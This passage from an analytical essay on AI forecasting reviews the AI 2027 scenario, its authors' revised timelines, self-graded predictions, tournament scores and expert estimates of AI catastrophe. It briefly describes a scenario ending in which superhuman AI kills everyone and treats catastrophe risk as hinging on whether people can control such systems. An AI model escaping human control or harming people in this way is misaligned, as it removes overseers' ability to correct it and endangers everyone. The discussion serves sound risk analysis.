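*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, combines the two approaches. It gives a detailed, month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up the company's research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the AI eventually kills everyone and another in which people slow down and keep control. The group also publishes probabilities for the main steps and revises them.

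The AI 2027 team never said that its story would probably come true. When it was published, lead author Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), he gave roughly a 50% chance that no AI would be able to outperform the best human programmers by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median date of 2030 for that milestone. Todd notes that the scenario was a modal forecast rather than a median one.

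A mode is the single most likely value, and it can fall well before the median. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the milestone has a 75% chance of not arriving that year, and the median falls in 2029. A writer who wants one concrete story might reasonably set it in 2027. The whole story has much less than a 25% chance of coming true, because it also specifies what China does, how the public reacts and what one company earns.

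Many readers missed this distinction. The authors had published their doubts, but a vivid story with a year in its title was easier to remember than the probabilities. The scenario's web page received nearly a million visits, and US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it. When the authors moved their dates later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". Kokotajlo replied that the team's dates had always been later than 2027 and were now slightly later still.

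The dates have since moved back and forth. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is AI that programs so well that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The project's forecasters shortened their timelines slightly in August. In November METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this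 a 50% chance before 2029.

The November revision came from a forecast that went badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance with Kokotajlo's settings, and an even lower chance with his co-authors' settings. They acknowledged this at the top of their post and looked for faults in the model, without reaching firm conclusions. The 1.7 figure was itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up from all causes of anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

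Forecasters should revise their dates when they receive strong evidence, even by years within months, though it is fair to ask how useful such a changeable date is. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than revisions in one, because if everybody knows that a forecast will be later next quarter, the forecaster should have made it later already.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their scenario's early predictions, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how long developments took with how long they had predicted. If a development predicted to take ten months took 15, progress was at 67% of the predicted pace. They put the overall pace at about 65%. The best AI scored 74.5% on a test of software repair in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI agents were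 impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in use, as predicted.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The update also lists clear misses. In the story, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the public cared about AI much more than the chosen survey showed. Revenue, however, was higher than in the story. By Todd's figures, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the story.

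One drawback is that the authors grade their own predictions and choose how to average the results. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, not 65%. But they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone can apply a different method.

### Two readings of the errors

This record offers plenty of support to people who distrust probabilities. Experts and superforecasters gave low odds to events that happened within three years, and the modellers who watched AI most closely gave under a 4% chance to a speed-up that METR's estimate implied less than three months later. A government that had taken the 2.3% forecast in 2022 as a reason to ignore AI mathematics would have been unprepared for a gold medal, while one that had kept a gold medal on its list of plausible futures would have been ready.

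The odds were low because the forecasters believed a gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely, not because the institute asked for numbers. If it had asked only whether a gold medal was plausible, many of them would presumably have said no, and it would not have been on the list. Those who said yes could still have privately believed that it would never happen.

Numerical forecasts made it possible to find mistakes and work out who had made them. The institute could establish that superforecasters had given the gold medal about a quarter of the probability that experts had, and Todd could trace a bad forecast to a misreading of exponential growth and stop repeating it. A panel that calls a future plausible cannot learn in this way, because no later event counts against that judgement. Scenario writers can get part of the benefit by including dated details, as the British officials did with their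 turning points for 2025, but readers still cannot tell how likely the writers thought each detail was.

Publishing how past forecasts scored does not automatically make later ones accurate. The institute had published its findings about the 2022 tournament by September 2025, but the expert panel's benchmark forecasts that winter were still too low.

### Short-run scores and catastrophe

The institute found correlations close to zero between the participants' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and their views on long-term risks. The best forecasters were about as worried as the others, so these scores don't show whose estimate of extinction to believe.

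Waiting for the outcome will hardly help either. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival to 2100 would barely favor one group over the other. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03. Someone who began with no preference between the groups should therefore end up only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

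A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to such unusual ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are also unusually sensitive to wording. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording.

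The scores bear on one part of the problem, how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separates this from the rest. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The typical expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Leaving out the cases in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If a run of forecasts that proved too low persuades them to raise rapid progress to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. The record of benchmark forecasts doesn't test the 2% and 10% estimates, which depend on whether people can control such systems.

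Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The typical expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. That is roughly a 31% chance by 2035. It is harder to know what such an event would imply about larger disasters. It might be evidence that people are losing control of AI, but some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a larger catastrophe could happen.
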